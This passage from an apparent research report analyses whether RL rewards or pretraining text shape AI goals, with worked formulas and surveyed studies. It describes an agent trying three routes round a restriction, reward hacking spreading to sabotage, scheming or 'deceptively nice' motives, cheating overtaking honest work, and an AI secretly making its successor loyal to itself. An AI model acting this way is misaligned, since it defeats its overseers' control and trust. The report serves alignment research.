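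An agent that tries three routes to the same edit shows some of the persistence and plasticity of goal-directed behaviour. But the users supplied the goal when they asked it to solve a problem, so what remains to be explained is its disposition to override a restriction. RL on outcomes could well produce that disposition, because it rewards solving the problem and may not penalise breaking a rule. Pretraining on text about determined programmers could also produce it. The incident doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody gave the same job to a copy of the model with less RL.

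The group's fictional scenario suggests how a means could become an end. An AI learns in training that gathering information and resources helps it succeed. At first it reasons that it needs them to be a helpful assistant. That reasoning takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes it, and the AI keeps gathering them for their own sake. The scenario is speculative, but it describes a specific mechanism that starts from the Assistant character.

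The group expects all this to grow with the scale of RL. It relies on an analysis in which the research organisation Epoch AI suggested that reasoning training would rise from 1–10% of computing to 50% by 2026. The group admits it knows of no formal argument that a training stage's share of computing equals its share of influence on a model's values.

Shen and colleagues trained small language models on records of human chess games, then used RL on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. The best share of computing to spend on RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. But the models that best predicted human games in pretraining also solved the most puzzles after RL, and the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 to 0.99 as the amount of RL increased. These results concern skill and not values, but they show that the effect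 of pretraining became easier to see as RL's share of the computing grew.

### Reward need not become the thing pursued

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner objected to saying that agents "want" reward. In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to set how strongly it reinforces the computations that came before it. The network does not need to receive that number as input, or to have it as a goal.

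Suppose a month of hard haggling in the candle shop ends in a high profit. The update strengthens whatever produced the haggling, which might be a habit of answering quotes with counter-offers, an aim of keeping costs low, or an imitation of a tough market trader. None of these is a desire for reward, and only the second is a desire to save money. Hubinger and colleagues make the compatible point that once training is over, the agent's behavior no longer depends on the base objective, only on what the network contains.

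Someone who holds the reward view can accept all of this, because reward training can make an agent's goals without making reward itself the goal. Similarly, it would be hard to explain hunger without natural selection, even though people don't pursue genetic fitness.

Supporters of this view can also argue that varied training favours goals over habits. Haggling, for example, saves money only when suppliers negotiate. If some simulated months include fixed prices or a fee for haggling, an agent that tracks its costs will earn more than one that always makes counter-offers. Across coding, browsing and trading, successful runs may have little in common except that the agent finished the task or satisfied the grader. An agent that aims to satisfy the grader would do well in all three kinds of task, even when the grader misjudges the work.

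This seems right, but it doesn't explain where the cost-tracking computation came from. The model may already have had it for writing about thrifty people, in which case reward only gave it more influence over the model's behavior. The reward view is much stronger if RL can create computations the model didn't already have.

### Does RL create behaviour or draw it out?

Researchers have studied this mostly in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

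pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a base model solves a problem 2% of the time (its pass@1), it has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64). If RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k, the model has become more reliable at things it could already do occasionally, which researchers call *sharpening*. If pass@k for large k rises too, RL has extended what the model can do.

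Yue and colleagues found sharpening in 2025. According to Shen and colleagues' summary, base models matched or beat their RL-trained versions when the models had many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a more direct check on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model. The researchers took 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it gave its most likely answer but got right after RL. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt.

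A small intervention can bring out such abilities. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring the model's performance close to that of its RL-trained counterpart. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) mentions that opening with "Alright" recovers much of the gain from RL in Qwen3, though the paper's full title describes RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make".

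The cues seem to get their effect from the training text. When the researchers replaced an existing cue in the training data with an arbitrary token, that token triggered reasoning instead. Different cues also led to different kinds of response to safety-related requests, so the behaviour latent in a base model includes dispositions as well as abilities.

There is also good evidence that RL can give models new abilities. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises its success rate on each step to 99%, the model will complete the task 82% of the time. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but in practice it could not do the whole task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that RL builds reasoning paths the base model lacked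 by improving its performance on sub-tasks it could already solve. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, likewise reports that models acquire new skills during RL by combining old ones.

The length of training may matter too. The 2025 paper ProRL claims in its title that prolonged RL expands "reasoning boundaries". In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a run that seemed to have levelled off improved from 30% to 41% accuracy after 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. The paper concludes that short RL mainly stabilises formats that bring out existing ability, while longer RL can add modest improvements in reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were essentially inactive in the first RL checkpoints and active by the end.

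Chess experiments have produced mixed results. In a 2025 experiment by Donoway and colleagues, small models apparently learned to solve hard puzzles from scratch, which is evidence that later training can create abilities. But in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025), two general-purpose models with 7 and 8 billion parameters stopped improving at chess puzzles under RL. Training them first on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 did not help. The researchers suspect that the models had learned too little about chess in pretraining.

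Experiments that control both stages explain some of the disagreement. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied RL to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from about 2% to 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially, though some early runs failed to improve. When supervised fine-tuning came first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning had already shown the model good solutions, so few were left to discover through RL. If so, some of the evidence for sharpening reflects the usual order of training stages rather than a limit of RL.

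The same experiment shows how much the gains from RL depend on pretraining text. RL alone did less well on harder, competition-style problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gains from RL far more than making the model four times larger did.

Shen and colleagues chose chess because they could calculate the probability of each legal move before and after RL, rather than inferring it from how often the model succeeded. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three. RL also reinforced wrong moves that the model already preferred, which helps explain why pass@16 barely rose in the larger models.

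*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that fits most of this evidence. RL improves performance on tasks where the base model already succeeds, and it may unlock new behaviour near the limit of the model's competence. It is therefore partly true that RL creates behaviour, but the new behaviour often combines skills learned in pretraining, and more relevant pretraining makes RL more effective. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much longer RL on larger models could change how much RL contributes.

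### Why new abilities are not new goals

Even if experiments clearly showed that RL creates new abilities, they would not settle where goals come from. Suppose RL teaches the candle shop's agent to forecast wax prices, which the base model could not do at all. The agent could use this ability to cut costs, to impress the owner, or to do whatever the owner asks. In the mathematics experiments, the prompt supplies the problem, so the model can solve new problems without acquiring a goal that lasts beyond them.

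RL could also install a goal without adding any ability. A base model can already write as a ruthless trader, and if RL makes it do so in every conversation, pass@k will show no new ability. The model would have learned the character from pretraining text, and reward would have made it the default. To learn about goals, researchers have to look at what a model chooses to do when it is capable of several things.

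### When only the reward differs

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, did this with a small artificial task. An agent has to guess a hidden label. It can answer at any time or first use tools that give unreliable clues, but each use reduces the reward for a correct answer.

The researchers trained the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on this task with two different rewards, one that scored only the final outcome and one that scored each tool call by the progress it had just made. The model trained on outcomes made choices close to those of an ideal planner that weighs every future step, while the model trained on immediate progress made choices close to those of a rule that looks one step ahead. This difference would matter if, for example, two tools revealed the label together but neither gave any information on its own. A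 planner would buy both, but an agent looking one step ahead would buy neither.

The difference persisted when the researchers reworded the task and tool descriptions. When they shuffled the descriptions among the tools, performance collapsed, so the models were using what the descriptions said. In a symbolic version of the task, the researchers gradually increased the credit each action received for later progress. As they did, the trained agents moved from one-step choices towards full planning. The shift happened when each step of delay reduced the credit to between 50% and 70% of its previous value.

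Both copies of Qwen had the same pretraining, so pretraining can't explain why they differed. This is good evidence that reward can determine an agent's decision rule. But that rule concerns how far ahead the agent looks, and both agents had the same goal of guessing the label at low cost. Wu and colleagues also caution that they only compared behaviour with a list of candidate rules, and did not identify the algorithm inside the network.

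### Cheating that spreads

Agents often score well without doing what the designers wanted, for instance by making a test pass without fixing the program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Agents would behave this way if RL taught them to pursue the score, but they would also do so if they had only a narrow habit of exploiting faulty tests.

In an Anthropic experiment published by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, a model's cheating on coding tasks spread to sabotage, which suggests that it had learned more than a narrow habit. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues add in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the model had learned about reward hacks from documents before reinforcement learning began, and that the wider misconduct appeared at about the same point in training as the cheating.

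Supporters of the reward view can point to that timing, but the reward was for passing tests, which doesn't require sabotaging safety research. The persona view explains the link more easily, and the success of inoculation prompting supports it. If the reward alone had caused the wider misconduct, asking the model to cheat should have made little difference. The model had also been given text about the hacks beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show what RL would have produced without that text.

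### Rewarding good conduct

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations to test these traits. They then replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the trait being tested. A comparison model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only.

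The model rewarded for good conduct did better on 44 of 53 tests that the researchers had not trained on, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 tests and declined by a statistically significant amount on three. In a stricter version, the researchers rewarded good conduct only in conversations about health. That model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

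To test whether the conversations had caused the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for being generally helpful and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model rewarded for good conduct improved on seven. Only the reward differed, so the reward caused the improvement.

Part of the improvement may come from caution. On the alignment tests, refusals rose from 13% to 24% of requests. But when the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests.

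The new conduct was also fairly robust. When told to play a careless medical adviser, the model rewarded for good conduct lost an average of 0.12 points across five health tests, while the comparison model lost 0.25. The rewarded model also held up better when the researchers later fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. But there it was compared with a model that had not been through this RL at all, so the resistance might come from any long course of RL.

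These results support the reward view's claim that rewards can change behavior well beyond the training tasks. They fit less well with the idea that RL creates goals from nothing. Rewarding honesty about medicine would be an indirect way to create an aversion to cheating at programming from scratch. The effect is easier to explain if the network already associated the two, as people do when they call someone honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may learn personas in pretraining and that RL may entrench one of them.

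They measured dispositions and did not run a blocked-route test. Their experiment also doesn't test the AI Futures Project's prediction that practice on neutral tasks produces a drive for power, because both models had plenty of ordinary RL. Comparing a reasoning model from one company with a chatbot from another wouldn't test it either, since the two would differ in pretraining as well as rewards. A fair test would start from a single base model and give some copies long RL on coding and mathematics and others none. Researchers would check that all the copies could seek resources or resist shutdown, then see which ones did so when the task didn't call for it.

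## The view that reward selects among inherited tendencies

Suppose that, before any reward training, the candle shop's agent haggles over 10% of quotes, asks for a bulk discount on 20%, and pays the asking price for the rest. On the intermediate view, these shares come from its pretraining text and help determine which habit a reward for profit will strengthen.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, attribute an agent's decisions to many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the network that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes earns reward. Its final influence also depends on implicit priors, their term for everything besides reward that makes a pattern more or less likely. Pretraining is one source of these priors. They judged that pretraining still substantially influenced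 the models of late 2025 after RL, since many of them had probably finished training without ever trying some kinds of cheating that would have earned more reward.

Unlike the persona view, this view does not require the patterns inherited from pretraining text to form a character. A pattern can be as narrow as closing every open bracket in a program. The view also gives reward a large role, since reward can turn a rare pattern into the dominant one. Mallen and Shlegeris expect imitation of text to matter less as developers optimise harder.

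### Reward with a penalty for change

During RL, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting behaviour. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability after some training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible balance is

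π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where exp(x) means eˣ and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and put the result into the expression above. It simplifies to β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Training can't change log Z, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another gives a version in odds:

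π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

This has the same form as the Bayes' rule calculation for the saboteur, with reward in the place of evidence.

Suppose an agent initially haggles 10% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 9, and haggling earns one point more than anything else it does. If β is 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², about 7.4, and haggling rises to about 45%. If the penalty is weaker, with β at 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and haggling rises above 99.9%, so reward outweighs the agent's modest starting preference for other behavior.

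When two behaviours earn the same reward, the multiplier is e⁰, or 1, so their original ratio stays the same. Moving probability from one to the other would incur a penalty without increasing the reward. If haggling and bulk buying are equally profitable and bulk buying starts out twice as common, it stays twice as common even if both become more frequent.

A behaviour that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches only about 2% at β = 0.1, even with a full point of advantage. If the starting model gives a behaviour zero probability, it stays at zero.

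### Reward without a penalty

Without the penalty, the route that training takes starts to matter. In the simplest version of RL, called policy gradient, the model has an adjustable score ηᵢ for each behaviour, known as a *logit*. The probability of behaviour i is

pᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ)

Each training step moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward R = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ fastest. Raising ηᵢ by a tiny amount δ raises pᵢ by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)δ and lowers each other pⱼ by pᵢpⱼδ. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives pᵢ(rᵢ − R)δ, so the rule is

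change in ηᵢ = step size × pᵢ × (rᵢ − R)

The bracket measures how much better the behaviour is than average. It is multiplied by pᵢ because the model learns from its own attempts, so a behaviour it tries twice as often gets twice the adjustment.

In the candle shop, the starting shares are 0.1 for haggling, 0.2 for bulk buying and 0.7 for paying the asking price. Say the rewards are 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.3, and with a step size of 1 the logits change by

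- haggling: 0.1 × 0.7 = +0.07
- bulk buying: 0.2 × 0.7 = +0.14
- paying the asking price: 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21

The new shares are 11.9%, 25.4% and 62.7%. Bulk buying was exactly twice as common as haggling before the step. It is now 2.15 times as common, although the two earn the same.

The gap keeps widening. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) explains why using the quantity exp(−η), where η is a behaviour's logit. If the logits start as the logarithms of the shares, this quantity starts at 10 for haggling and 5 for bulk buying. The paper shows that when training steps are very small, the difference in this quantity between two equally rewarded behaviours stays constant, in this case at 5. Training lowers both numbers, so they pass through 6 and 1, then 5.5 and 0.5. Bulk buying is then eleven times as common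 as haggling.

The table compares the two kinds of training at the point where the agent pays the asking price only 2% of the time.

| | Haggling | Bulk buying | Paying the asking price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Best balance with a penalty (β about 0.21) | 33% | 65% | 2% |
| Policy gradient without a penalty | 9% | 89% | 2% |

Barzdukas and colleagues prove two general results about this kind of training. Every behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward eventually vanishes, and when two behaviours both earn the maximum, the one that starts out more common becomes steadily more common relative to the other. Geodesic, an AI safety organisation in Cambridge, England, calls the second effect "rich-get-richer". Geodesic simulated training in small batches of sampled outputs, as developers do in practice. Even when two equally good behaviours started out equally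 common, runs ended with very different mixtures, because whichever behaviour happened to be sampled more often at first became more common. The final mixtures varied less between runs when batches were larger and steps were smaller.

How far the more common behaviour pulls ahead depends on the algorithm. Barzdukas and colleagues note that natural gradient, a variant that scales each step by its effect on the probabilities, keeps the ratio between equally rewarded behaviours fixed. Training with a penalty usually proceeds by gradient steps too, so a run that stops early can favour the more common behaviour even though the best balance of reward and penalty would not. In all these versions, the starting shares of equally rewarded behaviours decide between them, sometimes along with chance.

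### Motives that earn the same reward

The same arithmetic applies to whatever inside the agent produces the behaviour. Suppose the agent has reasons for both bulk buying and haggling, and we sort its decisions by motive instead. It aims to serve the owner in 20% of them and to raise its profit score in 10%, and in the rest it follows some pattern that loses money. During training, both aims lead to the same orders and the same profits. Policy gradient would then increase the share of decisions aimed at serving the owner to 89% and reduce the share aimed at raising the score to 9%. If the starting shares of the two aims were swapped, their final shares would be swapped too, and the owner would see exactly the same profits at every step of both runs.

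As with the red doors in the training mazes, the difference would show only when the two aims led to different actions, for instance if the agent gained access to the file where the owner records its profits. Geodesic simulated a similar case, in which an aligned motive and a misaligned one produce the same behavior in training but different behavior elsewhere. Training looked the same whatever the starting mixture of the two motives, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive led to good behavior in new situations.

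Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motive that could earn the maximum reward. In the candle shop, one agent might pursue the score itself, or the influence that comes with a high score. A second, which they call a schemer, might want something far in the future, such as a world full of candles, and make money so that its owner keeps using it. A third might have several narrower motives, such as haggling with suppliers and flattering customers, that together produce the best score. The motive the owner intended may not earn the maximum reward, because if misleading a customer raises the score, an agent that refuses to mislead anyone will score lower.

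*Inoculation prompting* changes what cheating means to a model without stopping the model from earning the reward. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* generalises this idea. A model that is nice and one that is "deceptively nice" get the same score, so developers may be able to steer a model towards the first motive without reducing its reward. If they forbade a high-reward action instead, training would keep pushing the model to find a way round the ban. Steering motives should create less of that pressure. The post also warns that a capable model could likewise preserve its own motives without losing reward.

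All of this assumes that the motives earn exactly the same reward, which may be rare. Geodesic points out that a scheming agent would sometimes defect and lose reward, so an honest motive might win even if it starts small. A small difference in reward matters more the harder developers optimise. With a penalty of β = 0.1, a motive that earns 0.01 more than another gains only about 10% in relative odds. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.001, the same difference multiplies the odds by 22,000. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that bundles of narrow motives should also do badly when training keeps presenting new kinds of task, because the agent has no motive suited to them. But they add that developers may use so few kinds of reward that a bundle does well enough.

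Watching more of the agent's usual work won't reveal which motive it has. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* recommends looking at the model's internal states, or intervening so that the possible motives would lead to different actions. Mallen and Shlegeris describe one such intervention, in which developers credibly offer an agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that seeks reward should accept, while one that seeks lasting influence should decline because it knows that developers will try to train the behaviour out of it. This test resembles the blocked-route test, except that it offers the agent a tempting new route instead of closing an old one.

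They use "motivation" more loosely than this report uses "goal", and they count the bracket-closing pattern as a motivation. An experiment can therefore show that reward selected among motivations in their sense without showing that the agent steers towards any outcome.

### When cheating pays better than honest work

The starting model has the most influence when the possible behaviours earn equal rewards. Geodesic also studied a case in which reward favours the wrong behaviour. The model can do its tasks honestly, which earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or it can cheat, which always earns 1. Honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, so they earn 0.8 on average.

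Suppose the model starts out with 20% honest work, 1% cheating and 79% failure. The average reward is 0.17. By the policy-gradient rule, the logit for honest work rises by 0.2 × 0.63 = 0.126, and the logit for cheating rises by 0.01 × 0.83 = 0.0083. Cheating earns a higher reward, but the logit for honest work rises about fifteen times as much because the model tries honest work 20 times as often. Early in training, the model's initial tendency toward honest work therefore appears to have succeeded.

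Once failures are nearly gone, training starts to shift the model from honest work towards cheating. At 99% honest work and 1% cheating, the average reward is 0.802, so honest work earns slightly less than average. Its logit falls by about 0.002 per step, and the logit for cheating rises by the same amount. These changes are tiny but always favour cheating. With a step size of 1, cheating would go from 1% to half of all responses in about 270 steps. From a start of 0.1%, it would take about 2,500. Making cheating rarer at the start therefore delays its rise roughly in proportion, but doesn't prevent it if training continues long enough. Geodesic found the same pattern in its simulations, where a run that seemed to have settled on honest work moved towards cheating when training continued.

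Chance in sampling makes the delay less dependable. In some of Geodesic's runs, a model with a seemingly safe start happened to cheat in an early batch, earned a high reward and learned to cheat from then on. Chance can also help the developer, by keeping a model from ever trying a form of cheating. In their simplest experiment, Barzdukas and colleagues used up to 500 steps of RL with 256 outputs each, or 128,000 outputs in all. A form of cheating that the model tries once in a million attempts would have only about a 12% chance of appearing in a run of that length. This fits Mallen and Shlegeris's explanation of why models miss some of the cheating that would be rewarded.

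A penalty for change can make the delay permanent. If a model starts with 10% honest work and 0.01% cheating, and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.1, the formula for the best balance gives 99% honest work and 0.7% cheating. Further training doesn't change those figures. With this starting ratio of a thousand to one, cheating stays in the minority as long as β is above about 0.03. But the penalty holds back rare good ideas as firmly as rare bad ones, so developers have reason to weaken it when they want a model to find new solutions.

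Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a similar conclusion from a different model in *Alignment by Socialization*. Their agent chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct, and it learns by counting how often its environment has rewarded each. If it has seen good conduct rewarded 900 times and task completion 100 times, it breaks the rule 10% of the time. If it then moves to an environment that rewards only the task, it needs about 800 more experiences before the two choices are equally likely. With ten times as much early experience, it would need 8,000. But violations rise well before that point, reaching 25% after 200 experiences in the smaller case. Brennan and colleagues also show that an agent with limited memory is easier to corrupt, and that later experience can weaken any rule except an absolute prohibition, which gives violations a starting probability of zero. The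 risk with a prohibition is that the rule may be wrong.

Their learner counts experiences explicitly, and their neural-network experiments used only small networks, so it would be rash to use either calculation to estimate how much RL is safe. In both, though, a good start can protect a model through a short course of training and still fail in a long one. A developer who tested the model halfway through couldn't tell whether the protection would last.

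### Planting the alternatives

Barzdukas and colleagues tested selection in real language models by building the starting mixture themselves. They treat a model as a weighted blend of *conditional policies*, each of which may behave differently in different situations:

π(y | x) = w₁π₁(y | x) + w₂π₂(y | x) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and each weight w is the chance that the model follows the corresponding policy. If this description is good, RL can change these weights without changing the policies.

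Their simplest blend has two policies, Alice and Bob. Both get multiple-choice questions from a standard science test, each preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly on A and refuses on B, while Bob does the reverse. Each starts its response with its name, so the researchers can tell which policy the model is following.

The researchers wrote four responses to each of 375 questions, one for every combination of policy and label. After supervised fine-tuning on these 1,500 examples, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise. The researchers then applied RL using only questions labelled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name.

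The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to 0% on B. The questions were the same under both labels, so the drop on B came from Alice's refusals there rather than from lost scientific knowledge. When the researchers rewarded answers on B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and accuracy on A fell to 0%. The gain on A was mostly a recovery, since the original model had scored 65% before the researchers planted the two policies.

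Several variations gave much the same result.

| Variation | Accuracy on rewarded questions | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 40% → 63% | 40% → 0% |
| Larger model (27 billion parameters) | 46% → 92% | 44% → 0% |
| Wrong answers in place of refusals | 40% → 65% | 40% → 15% |
| Two kinds of question in place of labels | 17% → 34% | 37% → 0% |
| English or Chinese reasoning in place of names | 38% → 87% | 55% → 11% |

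The version with two languages is the most informative, because the model's output includes no statement of its policy. One policy reasons in English and answers on A, and the other reasons in Chinese and answers on B. Rewarding correct answers on B raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those questions from 42% to 97%. It also raised the share on A from 40% to 95%, although the model received no reward training on A and Chinese reasoning leads to a refusal there. The reward did not depend on the language of reasoning, but Chinese reasoning spread because it was tied to answering on B, which was rewarded. The run used a penalty for change (β = 0.04), which was too weak to prevent the shift.

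Barzdukas and colleagues also planted twenty policies, each of which answers under three of six labels and refuses under the other three. Rewarding answers under A, D and F selected the one policy that answers under exactly those labels. Accuracy under the other three fell to 0. This result is worrying for developers because every score on the training tasks goes up while the model becomes useless elsewhere.

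Another experiment used years as the labels. Each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused anything later. The policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the fine-tuning examples, respectively. RL on 2025 questions made the 2025 policy dominant, at 81%, and further RL on 2026 questions made the 2026 policy dominant, at 96%. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout. Retraining on recent work only moved the start of the refusals to a later year, although some researchers have suggested it as a remedy for bad behaviour after deployment.

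This experiment also gives a rough check on the rich-get-richer effect. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer questions from 2025, so they earn equal rewards on those questions. The fine-tuning examples favored the 2025 policy by about 3 to 1. After RL, the 2025 policy had 81% and the 2026 policy had at most 19%, a ratio of more than 4 to 1. The policy-gradient calculation predicts a shift in this direction, but the change is small, and the fine-tuned model may not have started RL with the same ratio as its examples.

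### From planted policies to pretrained ones

These experiments are good evidence that reward can select a whole pattern of behaviour, including parts that were never rewarded. They are weaker evidence that models inherit such patterns from pretraining, because the researchers introduced Alice and Bob through supervised fine-tuning immediately before RL and chose their shares. The pretrained model didn't answer as either of them. Fully supporting the intermediate view would require finding competing tendencies that pretraining had left in a model, measuring them, and then predicting which ones RL would strengthen.

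The policies are also unusually well separated. Barzdukas and colleagues found it difficult to build a stable mixture for the version with two languages, and harder still to drop the labels, the names and the simple questions all at once. In an ordinary model, a helpful motive and a score-seeking one would probably share many of the same mechanisms, and either might produce part of a single response. Rewarding one could strengthen or alter the other. In OpenAI's experiment, rewarding good conduct in health conversations also reduced cheating at programming, which suggests that such effects can be large. The proofs exclude them by assuming that the policies stay fixed and only their weights in the mixture change.

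RL can also build behaviour that was too rare to measure at the start, as the chess and mathematics experiments showed. In principle the formulas can describe such behaviour as a tiny share that grows large, but a list of candidates drawn up before training would have missed it. Geodesic's simulations involve three options, whereas a language model can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. Geodesic lists the effect of adding options among its open questions. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original post, acknowledges that the model leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change an AI's motives. During a long job, an agent might reason its way to a new aim without any reward being involved.

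And none of these experiments included a blocked-route test, so they show reward selecting dispositions but not goals.

### Improving the starting point

If a model's state before RL matters this much, developers have a reason to work on it directly. Geodesic Research proposes using midtraining and early supervised fine-tuning to build what it calls robustly aligned *initialisations* before the long stage of RL that teaches a model to do difficult tasks. It thinks this RL stage may be the most important source of misalignment, and that misaligned habits may be hard to remove once a model has learned them.

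It lists four properties the starting model should have. The model should avoid trying out misaligned patterns of thought, and resist learning them if training rewards them. Any that it does learn should not spread to new situations, and one narrow fault should not turn into broad misalignment, as one did in the experiments with insecure code. The first property corresponds to a low starting share in the formulas. The others depend on how behaviours are connected inside the network, which the formulas do not represent.

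Geodesic Research plans to prepare copies of large public models in different ways and then train them with realistic RL for agents, mostly using Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. Young, who writes about this work, calls the target "proto-training gaming", an early form of behaving well because training rewards it, and predicts that RL will select for it. This is a much better test of the intermediate view than Alice and Bob, because nobody will have planted the misbehaviour as a ready-made policy. However, the interventions come after pretraining, so a good result would show that the starting point of RL matters but would be only indirect evidence of how much of that starting point came from the original text.

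One commenter on the proposal, who works on testing self-driving cars and computer chips, objects that researchers can only write flawed rewards they have thought of, and the dangerous flaws may be ones nobody has thought of. A starting model could pass every test based on those rewards and still encounter a rewarded form of cheating that its training had not prepared it for.

There is some reason to doubt that a good start lasts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that additional RL outweighed the effect of midtraining on tests far from the midtraining documents. The calculation with honest work and cheating allows for that result, but with shorter RL or a stronger penalty it could also allow for the opposite.

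*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* suggests accepting that models will learn some cheating during RL and trying to limit the damage. Developers would train the model on stories about AI systems that exploit faulty tests but are otherwise decent, so that learning to cheat would not lead to other harmful behavior. This would add a policy that cheats but is otherwise well-meaning to the mixture, in the hope that RL would select it over a malicious policy that also cheats. The post acknowledges that such stories could also make the model more likely to think of cheating, so it might start earlier, cheat more often, and carry the habit into its work for users.

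## Whether dispositions from text survive post-training

Stories about decent AI systems can help only if they change how a model behaves and the change outlasts later training. The same conditions apply to a feared outcome that researchers call *self-fulfilling misalignment*, in which a model told it is an AI assistant behaves like the murderous machines in its training text.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, called for experiments on the idea that models learn misbehaviour from text predicting it. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that much of the misbehaviour found in models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions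 may have been right, researchers may only find what they look for, or the models may have learned the behaviour from the predictions.

Transformer also reports that, during training, Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's own published research. Anthropic thought this was probably because the training data included transcripts from that research, and it took extra steps to remove the behaviour. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require training a second model without the transcripts.

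### Four models that differ in what they read about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, made that kind of comparison. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI. Their four main models were:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, with whatever it happens to include about AI.
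- **Filtered:** the same text after a keyword filter had removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents.
- **Misaligned documents added:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action.
- **Aligned documents added:** ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI faces a similar choice and acts well.

The synthetic documents imitate research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries.

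Tice and colleagues tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The misalignment rate is the share of answers in which the model chose the harmful action. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, half of them with the answers in reverse order.

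Of the scenarios, 2,671 came from articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered these situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook. Tice and colleagues wrote no documents for those, so they could check whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

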